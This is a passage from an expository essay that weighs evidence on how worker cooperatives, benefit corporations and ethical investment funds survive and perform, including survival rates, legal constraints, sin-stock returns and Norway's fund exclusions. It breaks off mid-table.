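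These figures do not measure the effect of worker ownership, since every firm in the comparison is a cooperative. They may mostly reflect the advantage of an existing business, which already has customers and trained staff. Workers may also decline to buy the firms with the worst prospects. Mirabel warns that he could not rule out this kind of bias.

Benveniste's study of Italian worker buyouts comes closer to a causal estimate because it follows firms before and after their workers took over. It matched 93 of the 140 buyouts with usable records to 326 conventional firms in the same broad sector, with similar wages, size and hiring three years before the restructuring. Survival was nearly identical after one year, but after five years roughly 81% of the buyouts had survived, compared with 68% of the conventional firms. Because the study included so few buyouts, the margin of error on that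 13-point gap is about nine points either way.

Pay may help explain the longer survival. Base wages fell by about 9% relative to the comparison firms, but members of Italian cooperatives can also receive a share of profits at the end of the year. The accounts needed to estimate that share were available for only 34 buyouts. In those firms, base wages fell by about 5%, and total pay would have been 2.4% higher than in the comparison firms if the cooperatives had paid out as much as the law allows. Many cooperatives distribute nothing in a given year, so the true change in total pay probably lies between those two figures. Either way, the firm spends less on wages in a bad year, when it is most likely to close.

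The results are also relevant to the fear that skilled workers will leave. Wages near the top of each firm's pay scale fell by 12.7%, while those near the bottom fell by 3.5%. Employees who stayed saw the same pattern, so the narrowing was not caused only by well-paid people leaving. Some managers do seem to have left before the takeover without being replaced, and the buyouts became about 30% more likely to have no managers. Employment dropped by about 36% in the first year and recovered within two years. Many of those who left probably did not want to put their unemployment benefits into the new firm.

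Benveniste found no loss of productivity. Value added (sales minus the cost of goods and services bought in) per worker was 14% higher than in the comparison firms, with a 95% confidence interval from 6% lower to 39% higher. In a simple comparison with conventional firms in the same province and industry, Italian cooperatives would have appeared about 30% less productive. Much of that difference must come from the kinds of firms that are cooperatives, rather than from the effect of being one.

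The evidence on investment is less reassuring about the horizon problem. Assets per worker were about 21% lower in the buyouts. The difference is not statistically significant, but the confidence interval runs from 47% lower to 18% higher, so the study cannot rule out serious underinvestment. Five years may also be too short for the damage from underinvestment to show.

Of the studies described here, this one probably gives the best evidence on the effects of worker ownership. The matched firms were on similar paths before the takeover, and some workers seem to have learned of the option only by chance, from an accountant or a bankruptcy administrator. But the buyouts could draw on subsidized loans and on a state-backed agency that matched the workers' own money, while comparison firms had access to other, possibly less generous, small-business subsidies. The estimates therefore combine the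 effects of worker ownership and the Italian support system, and they apply to troubled firms that workers chose to save. The Uruguayan and French survival figures, which cover cooperatives in general, could depend more on who founded the cooperatives.

### How entry determines their share

If cooperatives don't close more often than conventional firms, they must be rare because few people start them. If E firms open each year and a share h of existing firms closes, the total settles at E/h, where openings equal closures. For instance, 100 openings a year and a closure rate of 10% lead to 1,000 firms.

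Suppose that 10,000 firms open each year and 0.5% of them, or 50, are cooperatives. Conventional firms close at 10% a year, so they settle at 99,500. With a hazard ratio of 0.71, cooperatives close at 7.1% a year and settle at 704, which is 0.7% of all firms. As long as cooperatives are rare, this gives a rule of thumb:

cooperatives' share of all firms ≈ their share of new firms ÷ their hazard ratio

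| Share of new firms | Hazard ratio 1.5 | Hazard ratio 1 | Hazard ratio 0.71 | Hazard ratio 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.07% | 0.1% | 0.14% | 0.2% |
| 0.5% | 0.33% | 0.5% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| 5% | 3.4% | 5% | 6.9% | 9.5% |

Halving cooperatives' failure rate would roughly double their share of firms, but that share would still be tiny if few cooperatives open. A failure rate 50% higher than that of conventional firms would reduce the share by only a third. No plausible difference in survival could turn 0.5% of new firms into a large part of the economy.

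The steady-state rule assumes that opening and closing rates stay the same for decades, which they seldom do. In Uruguay, new cooperatives equaled about 10% of existing ones in an average year and 7% closed, so their number was growing. For conventional firms, both rates were 11%. Cooperatives' share of all firms was therefore only about 1.1 times their share of new firms, while the rule would give nearly 1.6 times. If those closure rates lasted, the ratio would rise toward 1.6 over time.

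Cooperatives' share of jobs also depends on how fast they grow. Among Uruguayan firms that started with at least six workers and survived, employment grew by about 2% a year in cooperatives and 5% in conventional firms. After twenty years at those rates, a cooperative would be about 1.5 times its original size and a conventional firm about 2.6 times. Existing members may hesitate to admit newcomers who could outvote them. Olsen adds that this is especially awkward in retail, where growth usually means opening another shop and admitting a group of new members at once.

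### Why few people found them

Olsen uses a calculation to show why workers might hesitate to invest in a firm. If a firm needs capital k and earns a yearly profit π, its founders recover their money after k/π years, provided the firm lasts that long. Half of new American establishments close within five years, so founders who plan on five years need a yearly profit of at least 20% of their capital. An establishment that has already survived five years can expect another twelve, which lowers the required profit to about 8%.

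This risk affects ordinary entrepreneurs just as much, so on its own it can't explain why cooperatives are rarer than other firms. But workers usually have less wealth and less collateral. If a workshop needs $1 million and has twenty founding members, each must find $50,000, whereas one wealthy founder can put in the whole sum or borrow it against other property. In 1980, 70% of the money in American worker cooperatives had come from members or from loans by their friends and families. Banks often refused to lend to cooperatives, or asked for more control than the members would accept.

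The industries that cooperatives enter fit this explanation. Mirabel (2025), in *Do sunk costs nip worker-owned firms in the bud?*, studied new French manufacturing firms and the costs their founders could not recover if they closed, such as spending on a furnace built for one process or on training useful in only one trade. Founders were most likely to choose a cooperative where unrecoverable spending on skills was high and unrecoverable spending on equipment was negligible. He measured these costs for whole industries, so his results can't establish that any particular group of workers gave up for lack of money.

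Founders also have less to gain from starting a cooperative. Someone whose idea would earn $200,000 a year in profit could keep all of it in a conventional firm, but only $20,000 in a cooperative with ten equal members. An entrepreneur who wants to get rich will therefore avoid cooperatives even if they are more productive and last longer.

Starting a cooperative also takes more work than starting a conventional firm. The founders have to find colleagues with the right mix of skills, then agree with them on rules, pay and a business plan before the firm has earned anything. Those who do this work share its benefits with members who do little of it. This helps explain why sponsors have been so important. In the 1880s the Knights of Labor, an American labor organization, set up about 200 cooperatives. During the Depression the federal government supported some 250 more, with over 12,000 members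 at their peak. That support ended in 1938, and all of them had apparently disappeared before the end of the Second World War.

Olsen points out that none of these obstacles should do much to stop workers from buying an existing firm. The firm's assets can secure the loan, its riskiest years are over, and the owner can collect the value of the original idea in the sale price. American law also gives owners tax advantages for selling to their employees. Thousands of American companies, employing more than a million people in total, have become majority employee-owned through retirement plans that hold shares for the staff, but hardly any became cooperatives.

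Owners, lenders and employees are evidently willing to transfer shares to workers on a large scale. The plans they use don't have to give workers the usual voting rights of a cooperative, and most don't, possibly because managers or lenders are happy to share the profits but reluctant to give up control. Olsen leaves the question open.

### Why Italy has ten times as many as France

Italy's worker cooperatives employ about 506,000 people, according to Lomuscio, Tortia and Cori in *Worker cooperatives in Italy*. French ones employed 53,700 in 2019. Italy also has about ten times as many cooperatives as France, and the entry-and-exit formula shows that a difference in closure rates is an implausible explanation. If founders chose the cooperative form equally often in both countries and conventional firms closed at similar rates, French cooperatives would have to close at ten times the Italian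 rate. French cooperatives closed at about 10% a year between 1979 and 2002, so Italian cooperatives would have to close at about 1% a year and last a century on average.

Mirabel and Lomuscio (2025), in *Explaining the rarity gap of worker cooperatives between France and Italy*, also conclude that closures don't explain the gap. They find that the obstacles to founding a cooperative in each country can hardly explain it either. Taxes offer no obvious explanation, since both countries exempt the profits that cooperatives keep in reserve or share with their workers, though Italy limits the exemption. Buyouts don't offer one either, because the Italian state agency supported only 310 of them between 1986 and 2021, and Italy has about 25,000 worker cooperatives.

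Their own explanation is that French institutions already give employees other ways to take part in running their companies and to support one another, so a cooperative adds less for them. Italian workers have fewer such options, which makes founding a cooperative more attractive. If this is right, laws that strengthen workers' influence in conventional firms can reduce the number of cooperatives.

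Mirabel and Lomuscio present this as a hypothesis. Comparing France and Italy can't test it, because they differ in many other ways, but data from more countries could. If it is right, cooperatives should make up a smaller share of new firms wherever employees already have a strong say, even if the cooperatives that do open last just as long.

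## Do benefit corporations survive as well as ordinary companies?

Founders who want their company to serve a purpose besides profit can register it as a benefit corporation instead of giving its workers the votes. Investors can own and control a benefit corporation like any other company, so it avoids most of the obstacles that keep worker cooperatives rare. *The Future or Fancy* (Dorff, Hicks and Solomon, 2020) cites sociologist Ellen Berrey's count of 7,704 American benefit corporations formed between 2010 and 2018, nearly four times Olsen's estimate of all the worker cooperatives Americans have founded since the 1790s.

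There is much less evidence on how long benefit corporations last. It is also unclear whether the legal form constrains a company enough for its survival to be evidence about how mission-constrained organizations fare.

### What the law requires and who can enforce it

Directors of a Delaware public benefit corporation must balance profit against other interests, but the law gives them wide discretion. Under the Delaware Code, a director meets this duty with any informed, disinterested decision unless "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve" it. Suppose a shoe company has named the environment as its public benefit and could spend an extra $1 million a year on a cleaner material. If the directors study the choice and have no personal stake in it, they could probably spend the money or keep it legally. Directors of a conventional company could also buy the cleaner material, as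 long as they argued that it would benefit shareholders in the long run.

Only shareholders can sue over a failure to balance these interests. Those suing must together own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. Dammann (2024), in *Publicly Traded Public Benefit Corporations*, gives the example of a company whose founding document, or charter, promises to support a city's economy. If the company neglects the promise, the city can't sue. Shareholders have little reason to sue on the city's behalf, because the neglect usually costs them nothing. The charter can also protect directors from paying damages if they had no conflict of interest.

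The company must tell its shareholders at least every two years how it has promoted its public benefit. It doesn't have to publish this statement or have an outsider check it, unless its own rules say so.

Shareholders can also drop the benefit corporation form if the board proposes a change to the charter and the holders of a majority of the shares approve it. Adopting the form once took a 90% vote, but Delaware lowered the threshold to two-thirds and then, in 2020, to a simple majority (Wilson Sonsini, *Converting to a Delaware Public Benefit Corporation*, 2022). Dammann points out that a company that gives up a lot of profit for its mission is a tempting takeover target, because a buyer could take control, drop the mission and resell the company at a higher price.

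California's version is somewhat stricter. Adopting or dropping it takes a two-thirds vote of each class of shares, and shareholders who vote against the change can demand a fair price for their shares, according to Terms.Law's *California Benefit Corporation and Social Purpose Corporation* (2025). Under section 14623 of the California Corporations Code, any shareholder or director can go to court, and founders can give outsiders the same right in the articles. But a company does not have to pay damages for failing to create a public benefit. The board must state every year whether the company failed to pursue its purpose, and if so, how. Such reporting rules have often had little effect. An early survey that Dorff and colleagues cite found that only 8% of the benefit corporations it covered had produced a benefit report.

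### Why certified companies are a poor guide

A company can register as a benefit corporation on its first day, but to become a Certified B Corp, it has to show B Lab how it already behaves. In the years the studies below cover, it needed at least 80 points out of 200 for its governance and its treatment of workers, customers, the community and the environment, and it had to renew the certificate every two years. About a third of applicants gave up in the later stages, according to research cited by Arikan and Tosun in *Signaling Authentic Corporate Social Responsibility and Financial Performance*.

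This difference in timing alone can make certified companies look more durable. In the earlier figures for American establishments, 51% survived their first five years, and 69% of those survived the next five. If companies usually applied for certification at age five, their five-year survival rate would be 18 percentage points higher than that of start-ups even if certification had no effect. B Lab has reported that its certified companies failed less often than others during the Covid-19 pandemic, but Staples and Sharma treat this claim with caution because of selection bias.

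Arikan and Tosun avoid part of this problem by following companies before and after certification. They matched 237 certified British organizations with 349 uncertified ones of similar size, debt, investment and industry, and tracked their return on assets (profit as a share of everything the organization owns) from 2006 to 2019. They compared the change in this return at certified organizations with that at the matched ones over the same period.

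| Type of organization | Share of the sample | Change in return on assets after certification, relative to matched organizations |
|---|---|---|
| Private companies and partnerships | 76% | −3.0 points |
| Charities | 14% | +14.9 points |
| Public limited companies | 10% | +6.1 points |
| All | 100% | −2.6 points |

Their explanation is that certification is expensive and that companies with a social purpose can raise money more cheaply from shareholders or donors than from lenders. Private companies can't sell shares to the public, so they have to pay for certification with more expensive funding.

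The loss at private companies is plausible, and it is large for firms whose average return was only 2.9%. The gains at public companies and charities are less convincing. Certified public companies were losing about 15% of their assets a year around the time of certification and earned about 2% afterward, while their matched rivals stayed near 7.5%. Companies that have just had very bad years tend to improve with or without certification. The sample is also small, with roughly 60 companies including the uncertified ones. For charities, the simple before-and-after gain was 3.8 points, far less than the 14.9 in the table, so that estimate depends heavily on the method.

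These figures cannot measure survival because Arikan and Tosun included only organizations that were still active and had profit figures for every year. A company that certified, ran out of money and closed would be missing from the data. If certification drove some private companies out of business, the true loss is larger than 3 points.

Studies of growth disagree too. Arikan and Tosun describe research by Parker and colleagues in which North American companies' revenue grew more slowly after certification than that of companies not yet certified. Paelman and colleagues found the opposite in Europe, where certified companies' revenue and staff grew faster. In a 2024 study that Staples and Sharma cite, certified companies did worse financially at first, but the gap shrank over time. This pattern could explain some of the disagreement, since studies that stop early would mostly capture the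 weaker early results. A start-up with little cash may fail before its finances recover.

### California's first benefit corporations

Staples and Sharma's Californian study is therefore more useful on survival, because it follows new benefit corporations from the start. They used the state's list of all benefit corporations formed in 2012 and 2013, the first two years of its benefit corporation law, and randomly selected conventional corporations formed in the same years. They checked both groups in 2016 and 2025.

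| Founded | Checked in | Benefit corporations still active | Conventional corporations still active |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 2016 | 25 of 64 (39.1%) | 48 of 90 (53.3%) |
| 2013 | 2016 | 30 of 42 (71.4%) | 38 of 50 (76.0%) |
| 2012 | 2025 | 8 of 59 (13.6%) | 16 of 88 (18.2%) |
| 2013 | 2025 | 10 of 40 (25.0%) | 18 of 50 (36.0%) |
| Both years | 2025 | 18 of 99 (18.2%) | 34 of 138 (24.6%) |

The groups are slightly smaller in 2025 because that year Staples and Sharma left out firms that had merged, converted or closed on the day they opened. They also checked whether firms that the state had suspended, for example for unpaid taxes, tended to become active again. Only two of the 105 firms that were inactive in 2016 were active in 2025, so inactive status is a reasonable sign that a firm has closed permanently.

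Benefit corporations did worse in every row, but the rows are not independent evidence, because the 2025 rows follow mostly the same firms as the 2016 rows. If the two forms survived equally well, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the final one about 24% of the time. Researchers usually call a difference statistically significant only when that figure is below 5%.

Missing that threshold doesn't show that the two forms survive equally well, because the samples are small. The number needed in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two survival rates, p₁ and p₂, is approximately

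n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 7.84 comes from the 5% significance threshold and the 80% chance of detection. With survival rates of 18.2% and 24.6%, a study needs about 640 firms in each group. Staples and Sharma had 99 and 138. If the true gap equaled the one they observed, a study of that size would find it statistically significant less than one time in four. It could reliably detect only a gap of 13 or 14 points, which would mean that benefit corporations survived at less than half the conventional rate.

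If the hazard ratio were the same at every age, the Californian survival rates would imply that benefit corporations have roughly 1.2 times the hazard of conventional firms, with a plausible range from about 0.85 to 1.6. Burdín estimated a ratio of 0.71 for Uruguayan cooperatives. Benefit corporations could therefore have a slightly lower hazard than conventional firms or a much higher one, but these data show no sign of an advantage as large as the cooperatives'.

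Staples and Sharma also compared how long the closed firms had lasted. Benefit corporations averaged 1,278 days and conventional firms 1,491, again not a significant difference. This comparison leaves out firms that were still open, so it doesn't show which group closed more often.

The study didn't adjust for industry, size or starting capital. Founders who chose this legal form in its first two years may also have been unusual, though it is hard to guess whether that helped or hurt their companies. A study of 640 benefit corporations should be possible, since Berrey counted thousands, but states don't separate them from other corporations in their published statistics. Staples and Sharma relied on a list that a state office compiled by hand.

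### Who invests in them

Benefit corporations may find it harder to raise money because their directors can spend some of it on the mission. Dorff and colleagues examined all 295 Delaware public benefit corporations that received early-stage investment between 2013 and 2019. The companies raised more than $2.5 billion, mostly from ordinary sources. Nine of the ten largest backers, ranked by the size of the funding rounds they joined, were conventional profit-seeking investors, including Google Ventures and Andreessen Horowitz.

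Public benefit corporations raised a median of $2 million per funding round, against $2.9 million for conventional companies with the same investors. The gap was small for the youngest companies but very large later, when the medians were $5 million and $21 million. Public benefit corporations still raised less after Dorff and colleagues adjusted for company age, industry, funding stage and year. The true disadvantage could be larger, because the comparison excludes investors who had never backed a public benefit corporation, including any who avoid the form.

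Smaller funding rounds could shorten a company's life by leaving it with less cash for a bad year. But these companies may have raised less because they had less ambitious plans and needed less money, in which case the legal form would not be the cause.

Companies that sell to consumers raised an average of about $13.7 million, roughly twice as much as the others. This fits the earlier argument that a mission is easier to afford when customers value it. It also fits what Dorff and colleagues call purpose-washing, in which a company uses the label to attract customers while pursuing profit as usual. The two explanations are hard to distinguish using funding data. The averages also depend heavily on a few companies, since ten raised more than half of all the money.

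### Whether the form binds anyone

Founders can write stronger commitments into the charter than the law requires. Dammann read the charters of all 19 public benefit corporations that had traded on a stock exchange by the end of 2023, leaving out one shell company that had not yet bought a business. He also compared 17 of them with 340 conventional companies of similar size that had been listed for the same number of years.

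Only four of the 19 charters require more than a simple majority to drop the public benefit status. Thirteen of the other 15 use such a rule to protect other parts of the charter, so their lawyers evidently knew how to write one. None of the charters makes it easier for shareholders to sue over the mission. Nine give some shares extra votes, which usually keeps the founders in control, but this protects the mission only while the founders still want it. Eleven of the 19 charters have some protection, from extra-vote shares, the higher threshold for dropping the status, or both.

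Dammann also counts B Lab certification, which 12 of the companies hold directly or through subsidiaries, and concludes that 16 of the 19 send some meaningful signal of commitment. He takes this as a reason not to tighten the law yet, especially since law firms with more experience of such listings tended to write stronger charters. But he acknowledges that certification reflects a company's past conduct and can't bind it in the future. Eight of the 19 companies have neither of the charter protections he looked for.

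The benefit corporations' finances differed a little from those of their conventional counterparts. They paid smaller dividends and had less debt, which Dammann thinks is consistent with spending money on a mission. Lower debt should also help a company survive a bad year. Their returns on assets were not significantly different. Their boards were almost the same, and so were their ratings for social and environmental conduct, which is some evidence that the form did not change their behavior much. Fisch and Solomon (2021), in *The “Value” of a Public Benefit Corporation*, likewise find that the form differs little from an ordinary corporation apart from requiring a stated purpose.

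The shoe company Allbirds shows how little benefit corporation status can do to hold a company to its purpose when money runs short. It was a public benefit corporation and a Certified B Corp, made shoes from wool and recycled materials, and was valued at $1.4 billion in 2018. Quartr's *Allbirds (BIRD) Proxy filing summary* reports that in 2026 the board asked shareholders to approve selling the loss-making footwear business and amending the charter to remove the public benefit status. By June the company had renamed itself Smartbird and planned to provide computing infrastructure for AI, but it had no customers or data centers, according to *Allbirds renames itself Smartbird in AI pivot* (Constantin, 2026). A study like Staples and Sharma's would still count it as a survivor because it is legally the same corporation.

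Even a precise estimate of the form's effect on survival would therefore be weak evidence about mission constraints. If benefit corporations lasted as long as other companies, that could be because many of them give up nothing. If they closed sooner, it could be because investors dislike the label, whether or not the company acts on it. A better test would compare benefit corporations that have bound themselves, through a hard-to-change charter or a fixed share of sales given away, with those that have only adopted the name. Among listed companies, Dammann's four strict charters are far too few for this comparison.

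## What does it cost an investment fund to refuse whole industries?

An ethical fund's rules are easier to check than a benefit corporation's mission, and the shares the fund refuses trade every day, so anyone can calculate what it would have earned on them. Funds therefore allow a cleaner estimate of what a constraint costs than companies do.

### Why exclusion should cost something

A fund that refuses whole industries is expected to take on more risk, because it has fewer companies whose good years can offset bad years at others. Suppose the whole market swings by 15% in a typical year, and each share also swings by 30% for reasons of its own. A fund with equal amounts in 1,000 such shares swings by √(15² + 30²/1,000), or 15.03%. With 900 shares it still swings by 15.03%, and with only 20 it swings by 16.4%. A broad fund can therefore drop a hundred companies with almost no added risk.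 Dropping a whole industry adds somewhat more risk than this, because companies in one industry rise and fall together, and a fund without oil shares has less to offset its other losses when the oil price jumps.

An exclusion can also lower a fund's return if enough other investors refuse the same shares. If a tobacco company pays 10 a year per share and investors want an 8% return, the share costs 125. If many investors refuse to own it, the rest have to hold more tobacco than they would like, and they will do so only for a better return, say 10%. The price then falls to 100, and anyone who buys at that price earns two points a year more than on other shares.

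The cost depends on when a fund sells. A fund that sold its tobacco shares at 125 and bought other shares yielding 8% still receives 10 a year, the same as the tobacco shares would have paid. It has lost out only compared with a rival that buys at 100. If investors later return to tobacco and the price recovers, that rival also profits from the rise.

### The return on sin stocks

*The price of sin* (Hong and Kacperczyk, 2009) examines alcohol, tobacco and gambling companies, whose shares investors call sin stocks. From 1926 to 2006, these shares returned 2.5 percentage points a year more than those of comparable businesses, such as food and entertainment companies, after adjustment for risk, according to NYU Stern's *New Study Finds That Investors Gain 2.5% a Year*. If sin stocks make up 4% of the market, a fund without them would give up 0.1 percentage points a year (0.04 × 2.5).

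Hong and Kacperczyk also found signs that these shares were neglected. Pension plans, which have to worry about public opinion, held fewer of them than mutual funds and hedge funds did, and fewer analysts followed the shares. Some of the extra return may instead compensate investors for the risk of lawsuits.

David Blitz and Frank Fabozzi replied in 2017 that two traits largely explain the premium on sin stocks. In every industry, shares in very profitable companies, and in companies that expand cautiously, have tended to beat the rest. Sellers of cigarettes and alcohol often have both traits. Once Blitz and Fabozzi adjusted for them, no significant premium remained. Suppose, for illustration, that each trait adds 3 points a year to the return of a company that has it in full. If sin stocks have half of one and a third of the other, the traits alone add 1.5 + 1 = 2.5 points.

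The disagreement matters to a fund because it determines whether the fund can avoid the cost. If sin stocks earn more because people shun them, a fund that refuses them can't get that return anywhere else. If they earn more because the companies are profitable and cautious, the fund can make up the return by buying extra shares in profitable, cautious makers of soap or software. But a fund that drops its tobacco shares and spreads the money evenly over everything else still loses the premium.

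*Shunned Stocks and Market States* (Han, Li and Onishchenko, 2021) repeated the original test with newer data and found that the premium had not weakened, although patterns like this usually do once researchers publish them. The premium is therefore unlikely to be a fluke of the original sample, but its persistence is consistent with both explanations.

### What Norway's exclusions have cost

Norway's fund can measure the cost of its exclusions by comparing its share index with the same index without them. Norges Bank Investment Management, which runs the fund, published the latest figures in February 2026.

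| Decision | Effect on total return | Effect per year |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusions for a company's products, since 2006 | −3.51 points | −0.04 points |
| Exclusions for a company's conduct, since 2006 | +1.10 points | +0.01 points |
| All ethical exclusions, since 2006 | −2.42 points | −0.03 points |
| Sales for financial risk, since 2012 | +0.68 points | +0.01 points |

Weapons makers account for most of the loss from product-based exclusions, and tobacco for some of the rest. Much of the gain from conduct-based exclusions comes from companies excluded for severe environmental damage. The last row is included for contrast and covers sales unrelated to a mission constraint. The fund's managers make those sales because they expect the company to do badly, and they can buy the shares back if it improves.

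A total loss of 2.42 points is consistent with a loss of 0.03 points a year. If the index returned about 8% a year, 100 invested in 2006 would have grown to roughly 466 in twenty years, and 2.42 is about half of one percent of that, or roughly 0.03 points for each year. According to Norges Bank's *Government Pension Fund Global Annual report 2025*, the fund as a whole fell 0.28 points short of its benchmark in 2025. That shortfall is about nine times the yearly cost of its ethical exclusions.

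The cost is low partly because the fund excludes so little. It still owns shares in more than 7,000 companies, and an investor that excluded more industries could pay a good deal more. The cost also depends on the period, because weapons shares do well when governments rearm, so excluding them could cost much more in one decade than in another.

The weapons exclusions are also the ones now in doubt. The interim guidelines of November 2025 stop the central bank from excluding more companies but let it readmit those already excluded. The state commission proposes letting the fund own nuclear weapons producers based in allied countries that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognizes as nuclear powers. NHH's *Norges Bank could take on greater responsibility for Oil Fund ethics* (2026) explains that this would let several American and European defense companies back in. The commission also wants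 the bank to try to influence most offending companies before excluding them.

Finance minister Jens Stoltenberg argued for the change on security grounds, calling it a paradox that Norway relies on NATO's nuclear deterrent while its fund can't invest in the companies behind it. According to News in English, two parties whose votes the government needs for its budget oppose the change. Evidently, a rule that costs a fund almost nothing can still be at risk when the politics behind it change.

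### What a small yearly cost adds up to

After T years, a fund that loses a fraction c of its assets each year to exclusions or fees has (1 − c)^T of what it would otherwise have had.

| Yearly cost | Wealth lost after 20 years | Wealth lost after 40 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.1% | 2.0% | 3.9% |
| 0.5% | 9.5% | 18.2% |
| 1% | 18.2% | 33.1% |

Few savers would leave a fund over a cost like Norway's, or even over the 0.1 points in the sin-stock example. But a cost of 1 point a year takes almost a fifth of the final sum over twenty years. Evidence on ethical funds is useful only if it is precise enough to distinguish costs this large from the small ones.

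### Ethical funds against conventional ones

Rathner (2012), in *The Influence of Primary Study Characteristics on the Performance Differential*, collected 25 studies with more than 500 comparisons of ethical and conventional funds. Almost 75% of the comparisons showed no statistically significant difference in performance. Chen and Scholtens (2016), in *Financial Performance, Costs, and Active Management of US Socially Responsible Investment Funds*, were a little less favorable. They read the literature, including a 2015 meta-analysis by Revelli and Viviani, as showing that ethical funds do as well as conventional ones or worse.

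In a typical result, *SRI Funds* (Białkowski and Starks, 2016) compared 117 ethical American funds with 1,617 conventional ones from 1999 to 2011 and found no significant difference in risk-adjusted return. But if the gap between the two groups varies by about 2 points from year to year, chance alone could produce an average gap of up to 1.1 points a year in either direction over thirteen years. A study of that length would miss a true cost of 1 point a year about half the time. Five hundred comparisons reduce this uncertainty less than their number suggests, because many of them use the same funds in the same years.

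Norway's figures are far more precise because they compare the same index with and without the excluded companies. They also leave out managers' skill and fees, which affect an ordinary investor's returns.

Fees probably matter more than exclusions for most investors. If the market returns 7%, the exclusions cost 0.1 percentage points, and the fund charges 1%, the investor earns 5.9%. An index fund with the same exclusions and a 0.2% fee would earn 6.7%. Over twenty years, the higher fee reduces the final sum by about 15%, while the exclusions reduce it by about 2%. An investor who compared the fund only with the market as a whole would mistakenly attribute the entire loss to the exclusions.

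Białkowski and Starks found that ethical funds cost no more on average than conventional ones, even though somebody has to research how companies behave. Chen and Scholtens compared 121 actively managed ethical funds with 21 that mostly follow an index, and found no persuasive evidence that the active managers did better. Only the seven actively managed funds that specialized in themes such as clean energy seemed to earn back their fees. Some of the other actively managed funds held nearly the same shares as an index.

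Investors appear to be drawing the same conclusion. In the third quarter of 2026, index-following funds took a growing share of the new money in European and American ESG funds, which weigh environmental, social and governance issues (Investment Week, *Passive flows increasingly dominate ESG funds in Europe and US*, 2026).

### How often ethical funds disappear

A fund company earns a percentage of the money in each fund, so a small fund may not cover its own costs. The company can then close the fund and return the money, or merge it into another fund. *Socially responsible mutual fund exit decisions* followed 534 ethical American share funds between 2003 and 2017, and 182 of them disappeared. Companies closed 53, merged 109 into other funds of their own and 20 into funds run by other companies.

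Small size and withdrawals in the previous year were the main causes of closure. Poor returns mattered less, and a fund's own performance had no significant effect once the researchers accounted for the size and record of the company running it. Each additional year of age cut the odds of closure by about 13%, so a fund had about a quarter of the odds of one ten years younger. Recessions made no significant difference.

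Religious funds were more likely than other ethical funds both to close and to merge, while environmental funds were more likely to close but not to merge. The study attributes this to fund companies preferring funds with a broad set of exclusions, which appeal to more people. These funds often exclude tobacco, alcohol and gambling anyway, so a company may expect religious investors to accept them.

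The 534 "funds" are share classes. One fund often sells several classes with different fees, so when a company closes a class to simplify its pricing, the study counts an exit even though the portfolio continues. The study also excluded classes that had existed for less than two years, so it probably misses some of the earliest failures. More importantly, it has no conventional funds for comparison, so it can't show whether losing a third of the classes within fifteen years is a lot.

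In 2020 Morningstar, a company that rates investment funds, compared the survival of sustainable and traditional funds based in Europe. Over ten years, 70% of the sustainable funds survived, against 45.9% of the traditional ones, according to Funds Europe's *Sustainable funds show greater survival rates* (2020). On average, 3.5% of sustainable funds and 7.5% of traditional ones disappeared each year. The hazard ratio is a little under one half, a bigger advantage than the 0.71 that Burdín found for Uruguay's cooperatives.

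The true effect of being sustainable on a fund's survival is probably smaller than these figures suggest. Demand for sustainable funds was growing fast in that decade, which gave companies a reason to keep even weak ones open. If some traditional funds became sustainable during the decade and Morningstar sorted funds by their final label, the sustainable group would also look too durable, for the same reason that Certified B Corps do.

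If conventional funds do disappear more often, that would help explain why Rathner found that studies which accounted for dead funds were more likely to show ethical funds ahead. Suppose surviving funds of both kinds earned 8% a year and funds that later disappeared earned 5%. A study of only the survivors would find no difference. If the study included dead funds, Morningstar's survival rates would give an average of 7.1% for ethical funds and 6.4% for conventional funds.

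Conditions have become harder since Morningstar's study. Investors withdrew $27 billion from ESG funds in late 2025 and another $935 million in January 2026, the fourteenth net outflow in a row (Greenberg, 2026, *ESG investing isn't dead*). Sustainable funds beat traditional ones in the first half of 2026, and their assets reached a record $4.24 trillion, but Morgan Stanley's *Sustainable Funds Outperformed Traditional Peers in First Half 2026* (2026) describes the inflows as modest.

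In the European Union, the stricter funds are doing worse. EU disclosure rules distinguish Article 8 funds, which promote environmental or social characteristics, from Article 9 funds, which must have sustainable investment as their objective. In the third quarter of 2026, Article 8 funds took in €41.9 billion, half the earlier figure, while investors withdrew money from Article 9 funds, according to Investment Week's *SFDR Article 8 inflows halve as investors take ‘more nuanced approach’* (2026). If withdrawals still predict closures as they did before 2017, the strictest funds are likely to be among the next to close.

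### Loyal investors and why they became less loyal

An ethical fund that earns a little less can survive if its investors stay anyway, as other constrained organizations survive on customers who will pay extra. Suppose a fund holds $100 million, charges 1% a year and costs $600,000 a year to run, so it needs $60 million in assets to break even. If investors withdraw 20% of the money after every bad year, four bad years leave $41 million, and the company that runs the fund will want to close it. If they withdraw 10%, $66 million is left and the fund still covers its costs.

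Early studies found this kind of loyalty. Investors in ethical funds reacted less to losses than other investors did, either because they valued owning companies they approved of or because they could find few other funds with the same rules. When the stock market fell in 2001, the flow of new money into American funds dropped by 94% overall but by only 54% for ethical funds, according to an industry report that *Socially responsible mutual fund exit decisions* quotes.

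Białkowski and Starks tested whether investors choose ethical funds for ethical reasons. If they do, events that make companies look bad should send money to those funds in particular. They compared flows into ethical and conventional funds around two accounting and financial crises, a major oil spill and a nuclear disaster. Ethical funds gained significantly more money than conventional ones after the two environmental disasters, which had nothing to do with how the funds were run. In the financial crisis of 2008 and 2009, investors pulled large sums out of conventional American share funds, while ethical ones grew in all but two quarters. Funds with more exclusions also attracted more money.

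But the same data show that investors had become about as ready to leave a badly performing ethical fund as a conventional one. Białkowski and Starks attribute the change to growth in ethical funds. When only one fund excluded tobacco, an investor unhappy with its returns had to accept them or invest in tobacco. Now that investor can move to another fund that excludes it.

Investors may therefore stay loyal to ethical investing but switch between ethical funds. The success of ethical investing attracted competitors with the same mission, so a fund can no longer rely on its rules to keep its customers. The withdrawals of 2025 and 2026 suggest that loyalty to ethical investing is also limited.

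### Whether the constraint binds

A low average cost is less impressive if ethical funds buy much the same companies as conventional ones. Artinger and Kreuzer (2026), in *Screening US mutual funds for social responsibility and irresponsibility*, examined the holdings of 139 ethical and 4,898 conventional American funds from 2013 to 2020. They weighted each company's ESG rating and number of scandals, such as tax fraud or human rights violations, by its share of the fund's portfolio.

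| Average for the companies held | Ethical funds | Conventional funds |
|---|---|---|
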